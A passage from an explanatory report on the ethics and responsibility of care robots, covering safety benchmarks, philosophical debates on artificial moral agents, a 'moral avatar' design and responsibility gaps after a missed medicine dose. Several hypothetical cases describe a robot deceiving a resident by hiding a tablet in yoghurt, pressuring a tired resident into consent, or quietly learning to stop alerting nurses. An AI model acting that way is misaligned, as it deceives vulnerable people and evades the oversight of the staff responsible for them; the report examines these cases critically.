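Planning models have also done badly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, an earlier test with 750 tasks. The most cautious of the eight systems tested rejected only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. *HazardArena* points out that such scores can make a clumsy robot look safe because it fails to complete a dangerous task, and a more capable one look worse because it succeeds. *HazardArena* therefore pairs each unsafe scene with a safe one that requires the same movements.

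*CAPSafe* (2026) tested whether models understand that an action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. The models struggled even though they received accurate written descriptions of their surroundings and didn't have to recognise anything on camera. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested 16 models on choosing a suitable response, from carrying on as normal to calling for a human, and found weaknesses in all parts of the task it examined. It also gave the models a history of what the robot had already done, which is important on a medicine round because a third reminder means something different from the first.

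### Language models and talking robots in care

None of these tests put a robot in a care home with residents. The talking robots now reaching care settings mostly do simpler tasks. CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* describes Mirokai, which plays music, runs trivia games and tells jokes at a dementia day centre in San Jose. Mistakes in these tasks are likely to do little harm. Staff hope the robot, which can cost as much as $80,000, will give them more time for hands-on care.

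In a New Hampshire home, a wheeled robot called Stretch reminds a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) reports that the robot asks whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no. This limits the conversation but makes a refusal easy to recognise.

Open conversation is riskier, as a project without a robot shows. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a language model that wrote care notes from recordings of 40 real interactions between staff and residents in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained useful information, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content and sometimes incorrect inferences. If a note wrongly said that a resident had refused her tablet because she was confused, a medicine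 robot that relied on it might treat a valid refusal as invalid.

### Recognising a bad request and noticing distress

Most of these tests measure whether a model recognises a harmful instruction or a physical hazard. In ordinary care, the instruction is usually harmless. For example, a carer asks the robot to help a resident with her breakfast. Halfway through the meal, the resident stops talking, grips the arm of her chair and turns her face from the spoon. A model could score perfectly on recognising harmful instructions and still keep offering her food.

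To notice her distress, the robot has to watch her throughout the meal. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested models on detecting unsafe robot actions in homes and found that they did best at five video frames a second. At lower rates they missed brief hazards, and higher rates added noise. A wince can also be brief, and the robot may be unable to tell from video whether she is distressed or reacting to hot tea.

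Azeem and colleagues classify sorting people by emotion as an impossible task, because scientists dispute whether facial expressions reliably reveal feelings. A care robot may do better to respond to what a resident does. If she pushes the spoon away or stops answering, it can pause, ask her what is wrong and fetch a carer if she doesn't reply. It doesn't have to decide whether she is sad, in pain or full.

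A useful test would therefore start with a harmless task and change the person's behaviour partway through. It would record whether the robot stopped after the change and how often it stopped for no reason, since a robot that called a nurse at every pause in a meal would soon annoy patients and staff.

### Does a language model remove the choice?

A language model can talk kindly, follow rules and finish tasks without anyone assigning a score to refusals, but people still choose between efficient and moral design when they select the training examples, write the instructions and decide which tests a robot must pass. If the examples show only quick, completed meals, the robot may learn to hurry even if no designer wrote a score for speed. *EmbodiSafety* notes that most tests of such robots emphasise task success, which gives developers a reason to favour it.

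The choice does become harder to inspect with a language model. An engineer can check that a planner's policy never presses a resident after a refusal, and can trace GenEth's clauses to particular cases. Anyone can read a language model's constitution, and the model can cite a rule as the reason for its action. Sermanet and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over unwritten common sense. But a care home can't tell from the rule how the model will apply it, and the model's explanation may not match what produced the action. The results for "Gypsy" and "Romani" show that a change of wording that should make no difference can change the answer.

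Models also change. Azeem and colleagues report that nobody can repeat their GPT-3.5 discrimination experiments because OpenAI has withdrawn the access they used. A supplier could similarly replace the model in a care home's robot, and the home would then have to repeat its safety checks.

Designers can keep some limits outside the model. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They tried a simple version on seven dangerous driving commands, and with some constitutions it caught all seven. That is a small test, and a second language model can make mistakes too. Ordinary code may be better for the most important rules. For example, a medicine drawer could lock after a refusal and open only for a nurse, whatever the language model recommended. But the model would still have to recognise the refusal, and a locked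 drawer wouldn't stop the robot from talking a tired woman into saying yes.

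## Should robots be given moral reasoning at all?

Suppose a care home buys a simple medicine trolley that locks its drawer and calls a nurse if a resident refuses her tablet or hasn't taken it after two minutes. The trolley doesn't weigh duties or interpret a constitution, and because it can't argue, it can't talk a tired resident into taking the tablet.

Such a machine has several advantages. Engineers can test nearly everything it does, because it does so little. Staff know when it will need them and can usually tell when it has broken down. Nobody has to settle which moral theory is right before it starts work. Residents are unlikely to think it cares about them, and the nurse who answers its call knows the decision is hers. The most encouraging results from Japanese nursing homes also came largely from monitoring devices that hardly interact with anyone.

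Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that anyone who wants to build artificial moral agents should have to justify it. They discuss seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for doing so and reject them all. Formosa and Ryan defend a cautious version of the project. So do Poulsen, Byford and colleagues in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), though they answer separately and often disagree. The contributors include the Andersons, Winfield and the philosophers Fabio Fossa, Erica Neely and Alejandro Rosas.

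### Do robots need morals to prevent harm?

Some machine ethicists argue that robots will inevitably enter places such as hospitals, where lives are at stake, and therefore need moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will enter such places but deny that they will therefore need moral reasoning. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. A life may depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do.

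Fossa replies that Corti avoids moral decisions only because the operator still does most of the job. If an emergency service replaced its operators, the system would take over any part of their work that calls for moral judgment. Corti therefore shows that a machine can be useful without a moral role, as long as somebody else keeps that role. Winfield, who has built robots with explicit ethics, agrees with the critics that such machines are not inevitable.

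Another reason for building moral machines is to stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people already prevent harm from machines in simpler ways. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If the aim is a robot that doesn't injure anyone, they say, its makers should call it a safe robot.

Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which they think safety is not enough. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, for instance when someone falls into a river. It may be able to protect only one of two people. Or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. In these cases they want the robot to make a moral judgment if asking a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

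Fossa gives an example closer to ordinary care. An illness has weakened a woman without affecting her judgment, and she decides to stop eating and let herself die. Her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is safe, but it is hard to believe that it treats her well.

These examples show that a safe robot can still wrong someone, but not that the robot has to reason about ethics. An implicit ethical agent could follow a built-in rule to stop and call a carer whenever she refuses food. Rosas thinks such rules are enough for today's health-care robots, but he expects this to change if robots have to make patients feel cared for, or once they can understand and act on facts of every kind.

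A separate argument for moral reasoning is that if designers can't foresee what a complicated robot will do, the robot needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such a robot works. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, but they did no harm because they were confined to a Go board.

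Formosa and Ryan reply that the drawbacks of restrictions can be too great. Robbins has suggested "enveloping" machines, the way a dishwasher encloses dishwashing in a box, so that they never receive unexpected inputs. Enveloping a self-driving car would require roads without pedestrians, and people everywhere else would still be exposed to the risks of human drivers. The medicine trolley's locked drawer is a kind of envelope with few drawbacks. A robot that helps someone eat can't be enveloped this way, because the person would have to be inside the envelope too.

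### Trust, misuse and a fourth glass of wine

Machine ethicists also hope that people will trust robots more if the robots have morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people trust each other but only rely on objects. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when a kettle breaks. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask the public to trust them.

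Formosa and Ryan think people can trust a robot in both senses, but they concede moral reasoning might make it less trustworthy. A robot that judges each case for itself is harder to predict. Its developers might even build it to deceive a patient with dementia, for her own good, so that she takes her medicine. Winfield wants an older person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her tablets, and to get a plain answer. He doubts that her trust would depend on the robot's ethics. The trolley's makers could explain in one sentence what it would do, so if anything the argument from trust favours narrow machines.

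A robot with morals might also refuse bad requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear which requests are bad. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car won't start if the driver has been drinking. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person at home a fourth glass of wine. Several defenders of machine ethics addressed the question.

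| Who answers | What the robot should do about the wine |
|---|---|
| Formosa and Ryan | Usually bring it, since people don't normally override each other's choices for the sake of health |
| The Andersons | Weigh the person's autonomy against the harm, and contact the doctor instead if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking |
| Poulsen | Put well-being before pleasure |
| Neely | Probably refuse if its job is to look after the person's health, but bring the wine if it is only an extra pair of hands |

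Neely adds that the harm to health would probably not matter if the person were dying and found the wine comforting. Part of the disagreement comes from such differences in the robot's job, and part from differences in values. The critics have a point if specialists in machine ethics can't agree about a glass of wine.

Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine with no grasp of the moral issues does no better, since the car leaves the woman stranded. That is true of a car with a single rigid rule, but its makers could add an emergency button that leaves the decision to her. Neely considers the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for moral machines anyway, because we don't expect other objects to prevent misuse.

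### Could robots reason better than people?

A robot never gets tired and has no favourites, so some machine ethicists expect it to become a better moral reasoner than a human. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that we could call it better only if we had a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. They add that good judgment may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make those decisions themselves.

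Formosa and Ryan think the advantage is clear in some cases even without a theory of moral truth. A driver about to crash can only react by instinct, while a car's computer has time to consider who would be hurt. On emotions, the Andersons reply that people often behave badly because they get carried away by their feelings. They think a robot must recognise other people's feelings but need not have its own. On the loss of skill, Poulsen recalls that Socrates expected writing to make people forgetful, and Neely doubts that people will consult a machine about every moral decision when they don't use a calculator for all their arithmetic. Formosa and Ryan take the danger more seriously and see it as a reason for caution about using such robots in care.

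The comparison with drivers has little relevance to most care, because a carer who meets a refusal usually has a few minutes to think and somebody to ask. Consistency also has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a mistake in a widely sold robot would affect residents in every home that bought it, while a nurse's mistaken view affects her own patients. Winfield is also unconvinced. He thinks the robot that hesitated between two others heading for a hole helped to show that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than people do.

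The last reason is that building moral machines would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people's actual moral judgments depend on emotion, circumstances and evolution, so a program built from ethical theories would reveal little about them. Formosa and Ryan mention the Andersons' claim that their software found a principle of medical ethics which nobody had stated before, though Formosa and Ryan accept that people might have found it without a machine.

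Even if this reason is sound, it supports only research. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can study them while the public is protected. Winfield called this premature in 2019, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop them commercially, though he too was sceptical about using such robots in the real world. Developers are now testing robot models with written rules about harm and people's choices, so the proposal is less hypothetical.

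### Can a useful care robot avoid moral situations?

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, considers two responses to the limits of existing robots. Researchers can keep trying to build ethical robots, or people can keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She sees some value in the first but thinks the second is more responsible.

On her account, a situation demands moral competence if it is ambiguous, depends on understanding the social context and has no single correct answer. Minding children, caring for older people and tending a bar all qualify, the last because a bartender has to decide who has had enough to drink. Paying out the right amount of cash and landing a plane do not. Deciding what to do when someone refuses a tablet clearly demands moral competence too.

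Sharkey's case depends mainly on what robots could do when she wrote. The systems she reviewed, including the Andersons' and Winfield's, worked only in very narrow situations. She also argues that robots can't feel pain or care about themselves, and so lack what may be the biological basis of human morality. Language models can now discuss a much wider range of situations, but they have also made serious mistakes in safety tests, so her advice is still relevant.

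Fossa doubts that a robot can follow this advice and remain useful. If a job requires moral judgment from a person, a machine that does the whole job must either use some substitute for that judgment or ignore the moral side of the work. Designers could program robots to stop whenever a moral question comes up, but Fossa writes that such machines would no longer be autonomous and "their appeal would drop".

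How far it would drop depends on how often the robot has to stop. In an invented example, a medicine round has 30 residents. A nurse takes 3 minutes to give a tablet to someone who accepts it and 8 minutes to deal with a refusal. The trolley handles every acceptance by itself and passes every refusal to the nurse, who spends another 5 minutes walking over.

| Residents who refuse | Nurse's time without the trolley | Nurse's time with the trolley | Time saved |
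|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 minutes | 26 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 4 | 110 minutes | 52 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 8 | 130 minutes | 104 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 12 | 150 minutes | 156 minutes | −6 minutes |

A trolley that never decides what to do about a refusal still saves nearly an hour if four people refuse. It becomes useless only if more than a third of people refuse. The calculation leaves out the time staff spend looking after the trolley and the harm of interrupting a nurse who is helping someone else. Still, Fossa's objection seems too strong for a routine task in a building with staff.

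The case for giving robots moral reasoning is more convincing when nobody can come quickly, because the robot's behaviour still matters while it waits for help. If the resident starts to get up unsteadily, a robot that stands still may let her fall, which is the kind of inaction that worries Formosa and Ryan. Designers can choose a response to this in advance, but they won't anticipate every situation.

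Sometimes the moral question is whether to involve a human at all. A resident might tell a companion robot that she fell in the night and ask it to keep this secret. If the robot calls a nurse, it has already decided the question against her. The home could have the robot report every fall and tell residents so before they confide in it. That would be fairer to them, but a robot that chats all day will hear many other secrets. Keeping robots away from moral situations is therefore realistic for trolleys but much less so for companions.

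Poulsen proposes a compromise he calls "limited moral freedom". A care robot may make moral decisions to suit the individual, but only in situations its designers have chosen, and never at the expense of safety. His example is a self-driving wheelchair. An impatient user can take the controls because her independence matters, but if she is about to hit something, the chair locks her out and takes over again. He would give no such freedom to a surgical robot, since a moral decision during an operation could injure the patient.

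The wheelchair is a good design partly because a crash could hurt other people. A resident who refuses a pill mostly puts herself at risk, so designers would have to limit "safety" to something like collisions and falls before applying Poulsen's rule to the medicine round.

### Living at home with a moral avatar

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) argues that robots that help frail people stay in their own homes for longer need some capacity to make moral decisions. Such robots could ease the shortage of carers and increase the autonomy of people who prefer to live at home, but only if nobody has to supervise them constantly. Without that supervision, a robot will face moral questions, such as how soon to disturb someone who hasn't moved for a while, or whether to send their medical readings to a hospital.

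The last step is questionable. The user could answer both questions on a form before the robot arrives, and a robot that followed the form would not be making a moral decision. So Misselhorn must also claim that no form could cover enough of what happens in a home. This is plausible for the robots she has in mind, which would provide entertainment and help with medicine, meals, washing and getting out of bed. It is less plausible for a device that only gives reminders.

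Misselhorn also cares about whose morals the robot follows. In the Andersons' method, the verdicts of ethicists determine how a robot weighs its duties. Misselhorn draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence and values differently. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially when those decisions mainly affect them. A robot that applied the experts' weights to everyone would be paternalistic, and taking the majority's opinion into account wouldn't change that.

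Her alternative is a "moral avatar", a robot that acts as an extension of its user's moral character. Developing it would involve several steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about what matters to them in care. They start from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need in order to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life.
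2. The researchers write scenarios from everyday care in which these values conflict.
3. Each user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot infers how she ranks the values.
4. The robot applies this profile to new situations and revises it when she tells it that a decision was wrong.

The user can override the care robot at any time. The robot also monitors itself, reports faults and switches itself off if it becomes unsafe. Its list of values is fixed and only their weights vary, so Misselhorn hopes it will not satisfy every preference. She doesn't think it should help its user injure or offend others, for example.

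A case Misselhorn takes from the Andersons' work shows why the weights matter. A patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and the likely complications are not too serious. The first three columns of numbers score each response on three duties, as the Andersons' programs do. Misselhorn gives no formula for the avatar, but a simple sum is enough to show the idea.

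| Response | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Total with equal weights | Total if autonomy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep persuading her | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

When the duties have equal weight, the robot keeps trying to persuade her. If her profile gives autonomy twice the weight of the other duties, it accepts her refusal. Misselhorn suggests that such a robot might protect a person's autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own values. Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants which found that a similar care robot, one that adapted to its user's values, was acceptable and usable.

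Misselhorn discusses several difficulties with the avatar. It would suit only people who are physically frail but can still make basic decisions about their lives, so it offers little to people with advanced dementia. Most of its users would need help setting it up. The robot could also misread a user's values, and if it learned them by watching her, it might invade the privacy she values. This is why Misselhorn prefers scenarios, though she admits they are somewhat cumbersome.

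Misselhorn also considers a worry from Kant, who held that human dignity comes from acting on one's own moral principles. Someone who delegates moral decisions to a machine may seem to give up part of that dignity. She answers that the avatar decides only when the user can't, and that training it exercises the user's moral capacities. She adds that if the user steered the robot by remote control instead, it couldn't do some of the same things, such as reminding her to take her medicine.

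Two of these safeguards work poorly together. If the user can override the robot, she is awake and able to answer, so the robot could usually ask her what she wants. The avatar is most valuable when she can't answer, perhaps because she is unconscious, but then she can't correct its mistakes either.

Her profile may also conflict with what she says now. Suppose she ranked health first in March but refuses to take her tablet in October. Her profile is a reason to keep persuading her, but Misselhorn's override gives priority to the refusal. That is right if she still has the capacity to decide. If an infection has confused her, she no longer belongs to the group for whom Misselhorn designed the avatar, and a person or a system has to detect the confusion.

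### Should a robot simply produce the best results?

The proposals so far mostly assume that a robot should respect the moral limits that bind a human carer. The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves challenged this assumption in 2017. Their position is that a robot should produce the best results, because deontological constraints bind agents and a robot isn't one. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

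1. Deontological constraints tell agents what they must not do.
2. Being an agent in this sense requires capacities such as consciousness and the ability to form intentions, which robots lack.
3. Constraints therefore don't apply to robots. What a robot does can be harmful, but it can't be wrong in the way that a nurse's act can.
4. We still have good reason to want better results rather than worse ones.
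5. So a robot should do whatever has the best results, including things that would be wrong for a nurse to do.

Many people who want moral machines would accept the second step. Misselhorn, for instance, calls robots moral agents only in a functional sense, since they process moral information without consciousness, free will or responsibility. The fourth step is also attractive. We judge a smoke alarm by whether it saves lives and don't expect it to keep promises. "Best results" means people's welfare as a whole, so the argument doesn't support a robot that maximises doses per hour.

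It might, however, support hiding a tablet in a resident's yoghurt. The natural reply is that designers and care homes are agents, and that buying a machine doesn't release them from their obligations. Sharkey describes an example from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, in which people who laid a landmine are still morally responsible when it explodes long after they have left. This would still be true if the mine assessed its surroundings to determine whether to explode, because people would have developed its rules. Similarly, a home that forbids its nurses to hide tablets but installs a robot that hides them is still deceiving its residents.

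A defender could answer that the nurse deceives a particular woman who has just said no, while the designers choose a general policy without knowing whom it will affect, and every resident might expect to be healthier under it. But if the policy is in everyone's interest, the home can explain it to the residents and ask their permission. The robot then violates no constraint by following the policy with those who agree. Those who decline have refused in advance, and the home has no better excuse for ignoring them than a nurse would. Even clear survey evidence that people expect robots to make utilitarian choices wouldn't change this, because a majority can't waive one resident's right to refuse.

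Even if constraints don't apply to the robot, they apply to the people who decide what it will do. The conclusion about robots may therefore be correct in a narrow sense without permitting designers to build a pure maximiser.

The case for consequentialist machines doesn't depend entirely on this argument. A robot that aims at good results needs no list of exceptions, and it can weigh a trivial intrusion against a serious danger. Misselhorn describes two attempts to design similar systems. Jeremy, an early program by the Andersons and Chris Armen, advises a user choosing between actions. For each person affected, the user rates the likely pleasure or suffering from −2 to 2 and enters its probability as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

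The ratings in this example are invented and cover only the effects on the resident. If the robot hides the tablet in the yoghurt, she will probably feel better (+1, with probability 0.8) but may find out and be very upset (−2, with probability 0.2). Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives 0.4. If the robot accepts her refusal, she may feel ill (−1, with probability 0.5) but will probably be glad that it listened (+1, with probability 0.8). This gives 0.3, so hiding the tablet scores higher.

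If the probability that she finds out rises to 0.5, hiding the tablet scores −0.2 and is not the best option. The deception lowers the score only through the distress she would feel at finding out, so a home could improve the score by making the tablet harder to taste.

The other design, Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, is a proposed robot that would look after one user's health and well-being. It would track her pulse, blood pressure and other signs, learn how her surroundings affect them, and call an ambulance if it detected a stroke. This approach suits emergencies well, because nearly everyone wants the same result. Misselhorn objects that the robot would collect large amounts of intimate data without any regard for privacy, which its user might value more than a small gain in health. The Andersons moved away from utilitarianism, partly because of concerns about fairness.

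A robot that aims for the best results must also judge results correctly. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be hard, whether or not they are conscious. They find it plausible that robots will lack capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. If much more advanced machines had these capacities, this would be less of a concern, but the machines might then have moral standing, and creating them to serve us would be troubling.

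This dilemma is a problem for the argument that exempts robots from constraints. If a robot isn't an agent because it lacks a mind, it may also be bad at judging how much being deceived would bother a resident. The Andersons would reply that the robot only has to recognise her feelings. But if it can't do that reliably, a firm rule against deceiving her is safer than calculating how much the deception would hurt.

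### Where the two sides agree

The defenders of moral machines ask for less than their critics fear. Formosa and Ryan don't want every machine to be a moral agent or every moral decision to go to a machine. The Andersons would keep robots from acting on their own where ethicists disagree about what is right. Winfield says that if moral robots ever became practical, they would need public consultation first and then stricter regulation than ordinary robots. Among the critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept robots in hospitals, and Sharkey thinks robots can offer people things they wouldn't otherwise have.

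Both sides also want people to remain in charge of difficult decisions. Formosa and Ryan's main exception is for cases where a person can't take over in time, and they suggest that machines could advise people when a decision isn't urgent. Misselhorn lets the user overrule her avatar at any time. Poulsen's wheelchair and Misselhorn's fixed list of values both depend on limits that people set before the robot starts work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would similarly restrict what a robot may do and where.

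Nearly all of them could accept the simple trolley for the medicine round, provided the home has already decided what it will do if no nurse answers. Sharkey would probably object only to calling it an ethical robot. The serious disagreement is about robots in private homes, where there may be nobody to call and a robot that stops at every moral question could leave a frail person without help.

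## Who is responsible when a care robot decides badly?

A care-home resident clearly refuses her evening epilepsy tablet. The medicine robot finds nothing in her record to suggest that she can't decide for herself, so it logs the refusal and moves on. But an infection has confused her since the afternoon, and she believes the tablet is poison. Nobody checks on her. During the night she has a seizure, falls out of bed and breaks her hip.

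Several people and organisations could have prevented this, and each has an excuse.

| Who | What might have prevented the harm | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's maker | Having the robot call a nurse whenever someone refuses an essential drug | The home asked for fewer calls at night |
| Software supplier | Testing the language model on confused speakers | It sold a general model and knew nothing about this use |
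| Care home | Updating her record, or having more staff on at night | It followed the maker's instructions |
| Nurse on duty | Reading the list of refusals | She was answering calls on two floors |
| Robot | Asking the resident why she didn't want the tablet | It did what its program and her record led it to do |

All of these excuses could be true at once. The resident's daughter might then hear five reasonable explanations and find nobody to blame.

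### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets these conditions. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what happens. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A simple medicine robot fits this pattern. If its manual tells staff to mark confused residents in the records and they forget, the care home is responsible. If they mark a resident and the robot ignores the mark, the maker is.

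Matthias argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that learn during use. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody in the building had set it to leave him waiting either. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are a normal part of its operation.

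A care robot could develop a similar fault. Suppose it learns which of its calls lead nurses to act. For months, the nurses have accepted this resident's refusals, so the robot gradually stops calling them about her. No programmer wrote that rule, and nobody at the home knows it exists.

But the maker chose to let the robot learn when to call for help, and could have programmed that part in advance instead. Matthias thinks society needs learning machines because many tasks are too complex for fixed programs. That may be true of coordinating sixteen lifts in a tower, but "always call a nurse about a refused epilepsy drug" is simple enough to program as a fixed rule.

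Makers and homes can also foresee mistakes without knowing when each will happen. If tests show that the robot misjudges one refusal in 200, and the home has 12 refusals a day, it will misjudge one about every 17 days. A manager who knows this can't tell which resident will be next, but can hardly call the mistake unforeseeable. Matthias replies that statistics about a machine's usual performance don't settle who is responsible for a particular error. He accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a machine without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. The daughter may not care much about the distinction, and could reasonably complain that the home ran the robot for months without anyone checking the refusals.

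### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. Applied to the missed dose, their four gaps look like this:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another. The nurse can't tell the daughter why the robot accepted the refusal, because she doesn't know.
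- In a public accountability gap, a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. This could happen if a local council ran the home and a private supplier kept the robot's workings secret.
- In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineers might assume that consent is the home's business while the home assumes that the engineers have dealt with it.

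A care home and its suppliers can do the most about the last gap, because it arises before anyone gets hurt. The gap also seems realistic, since nobody at the company Landuyt studied had deliberately chosen its robot's politeness settings.

A responsibility gap can arise even when the machine doesn't learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm for which no single member seems to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI makes it worse by adding more people to the chain and making their contributions harder to understand. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. On either view, even the simple trolley that locks its drawer and calls a nurse could leave a gap if the home never decided who answers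 its calls at night.

### Is it acceptable for nobody to be to blame?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this view by Simpson and Müller (2016). Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and society tolerates this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly tolerate failures by AI systems if the technology reduces the total risk and minimises the risk to each person, and if the accepted failure rate is as low as is technically feasible.

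The condition about each person is hard to meet in a care home. A robot that never forgets a round might reduce missed doses overall but miss more of them among residents with speech slurred by a stroke. Those residents would be worse off, and a good average wouldn't justify the robot to them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they object that Simpson and Müller assume we know which precautions are reasonable, even though lawyers and engineers dispute this for AI. Bridges have established standards of care, but it is less clear how many confused speakers a supplier should test a language model on before a care home uses it.

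They also think blame serves purposes that a low accident rate doesn't. It gives people a reason to be careful, helps victims obtain compensation and gives anger a legitimate target. Without a legitimate target, people may look for a scapegoat. In a care home this would probably be the nurse, because she was nearest and on the rota. But if she had 40 messages from the robot and two floors to look after, she had little control over whether she got to the important message.

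### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm by AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to explain one's conduct to those it harmed, rather than blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong.

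Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. Nobody should blame him, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to satisfy doesn't disappear. If you should take your children to the beach today but can't, you have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting anyone. Now that he has hit a child, the next best thing includes telling the parents what happened, assuring them that he took care and acknowledging his part.

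The robot's maker, its supplier and the care home all had some duty to guard against missed doses, and each arguably helped cause this one. If so, the daughter can demand an answer from all of them. This deals well with the moral accountability gap, since they can't escape her questions by showing that they weren't at fault. It doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, so a culpability gap may remain. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, and that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice, since they might spend a year referring the daughter from one to another.

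A home can reduce this problem by dividing up the duties before the robot starts work. The maker could be required to publish how often the robot misjudges refusals, and the supplier to warn the home before changing the model. The home could keep a list of essential drugs and name a person to review refusals within, say, 30 minutes. If that person has time to review a refusal but doesn't, blaming her is as straightforward as blaming a nurse who forgets a round. If the home gave her no time, the home is to blame instead.

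Duties assigned in advance won't cover every accident. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could also take responsibility afterwards through a speech act, roughly by declaring that they do. A manager who told the daughter "this was our robot, and we will answer for it" would at least give her one person to talk to. But a home shouldn't be able to press a junior nurse into declaring the same.

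In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) offer a way to decide which duties people should keep. They distinguish goal-directed activities, which aim at a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, whose point lies largely in doing them. Most care involves both. They think a care home may delegate the goal-directed part to a robot, as long as it doesn't hand over a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented part. On the medicine round, bringing a resident the right tablet is goal-directed. Finding out why the resident refuses it is largely practice-oriented, so on their view a person should remain responsible for that, even if the robot asks the first question.

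### How the robot's design shifts responsibility

How many people share in the decision depends on how the robot makes it. The table compares designs from earlier in the report, assuming each robot accepted the refusal and moved on.

| Design | Who made the moral choice | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser scored on doses per hour | Whoever chose the score | The score and its settings |
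| Planner with a constraint | Whoever wrote the rule about refusals | The rule, and whether the robot followed it |
| Principle learned from ethicists' verdicts | The ethicists, and whoever chose the cases and entered the facts about the drug | The clause that applied and the cases behind it |
| Language model with written rules | The rule writers, the model's trainers and whoever wrote the prompt | The rules and the log, but not exactly how the model applied them |
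| Moral avatar | The resident, through her stated values, and whoever designed the questions | Her profile and how the robot used it |

The investigation is fairly short for the optimiser. The robot left because leaving scored best, and somebody had decided that a refused dose should not lower its score. That person made a moral decision, though they may never have thought of it as one. Other people can share responsibility if they adjust the score later, for instance when a manager raises the deduction for the robot's time.

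A robot that weighs moral considerations may make better decisions, but more people contribute to each one. If the ethicists judged a similar case wrongly and an overseer also entered the wrong harm for a missed dose, both errors affect the robot's decision. More uncomfortably, a home could use the avatar to tell the daughter that her mother had ranked autonomy above health, which makes the missed dose sound like her mother's own choice. That would be unfair if nobody had asked the mother what the robot should do when she was confused.

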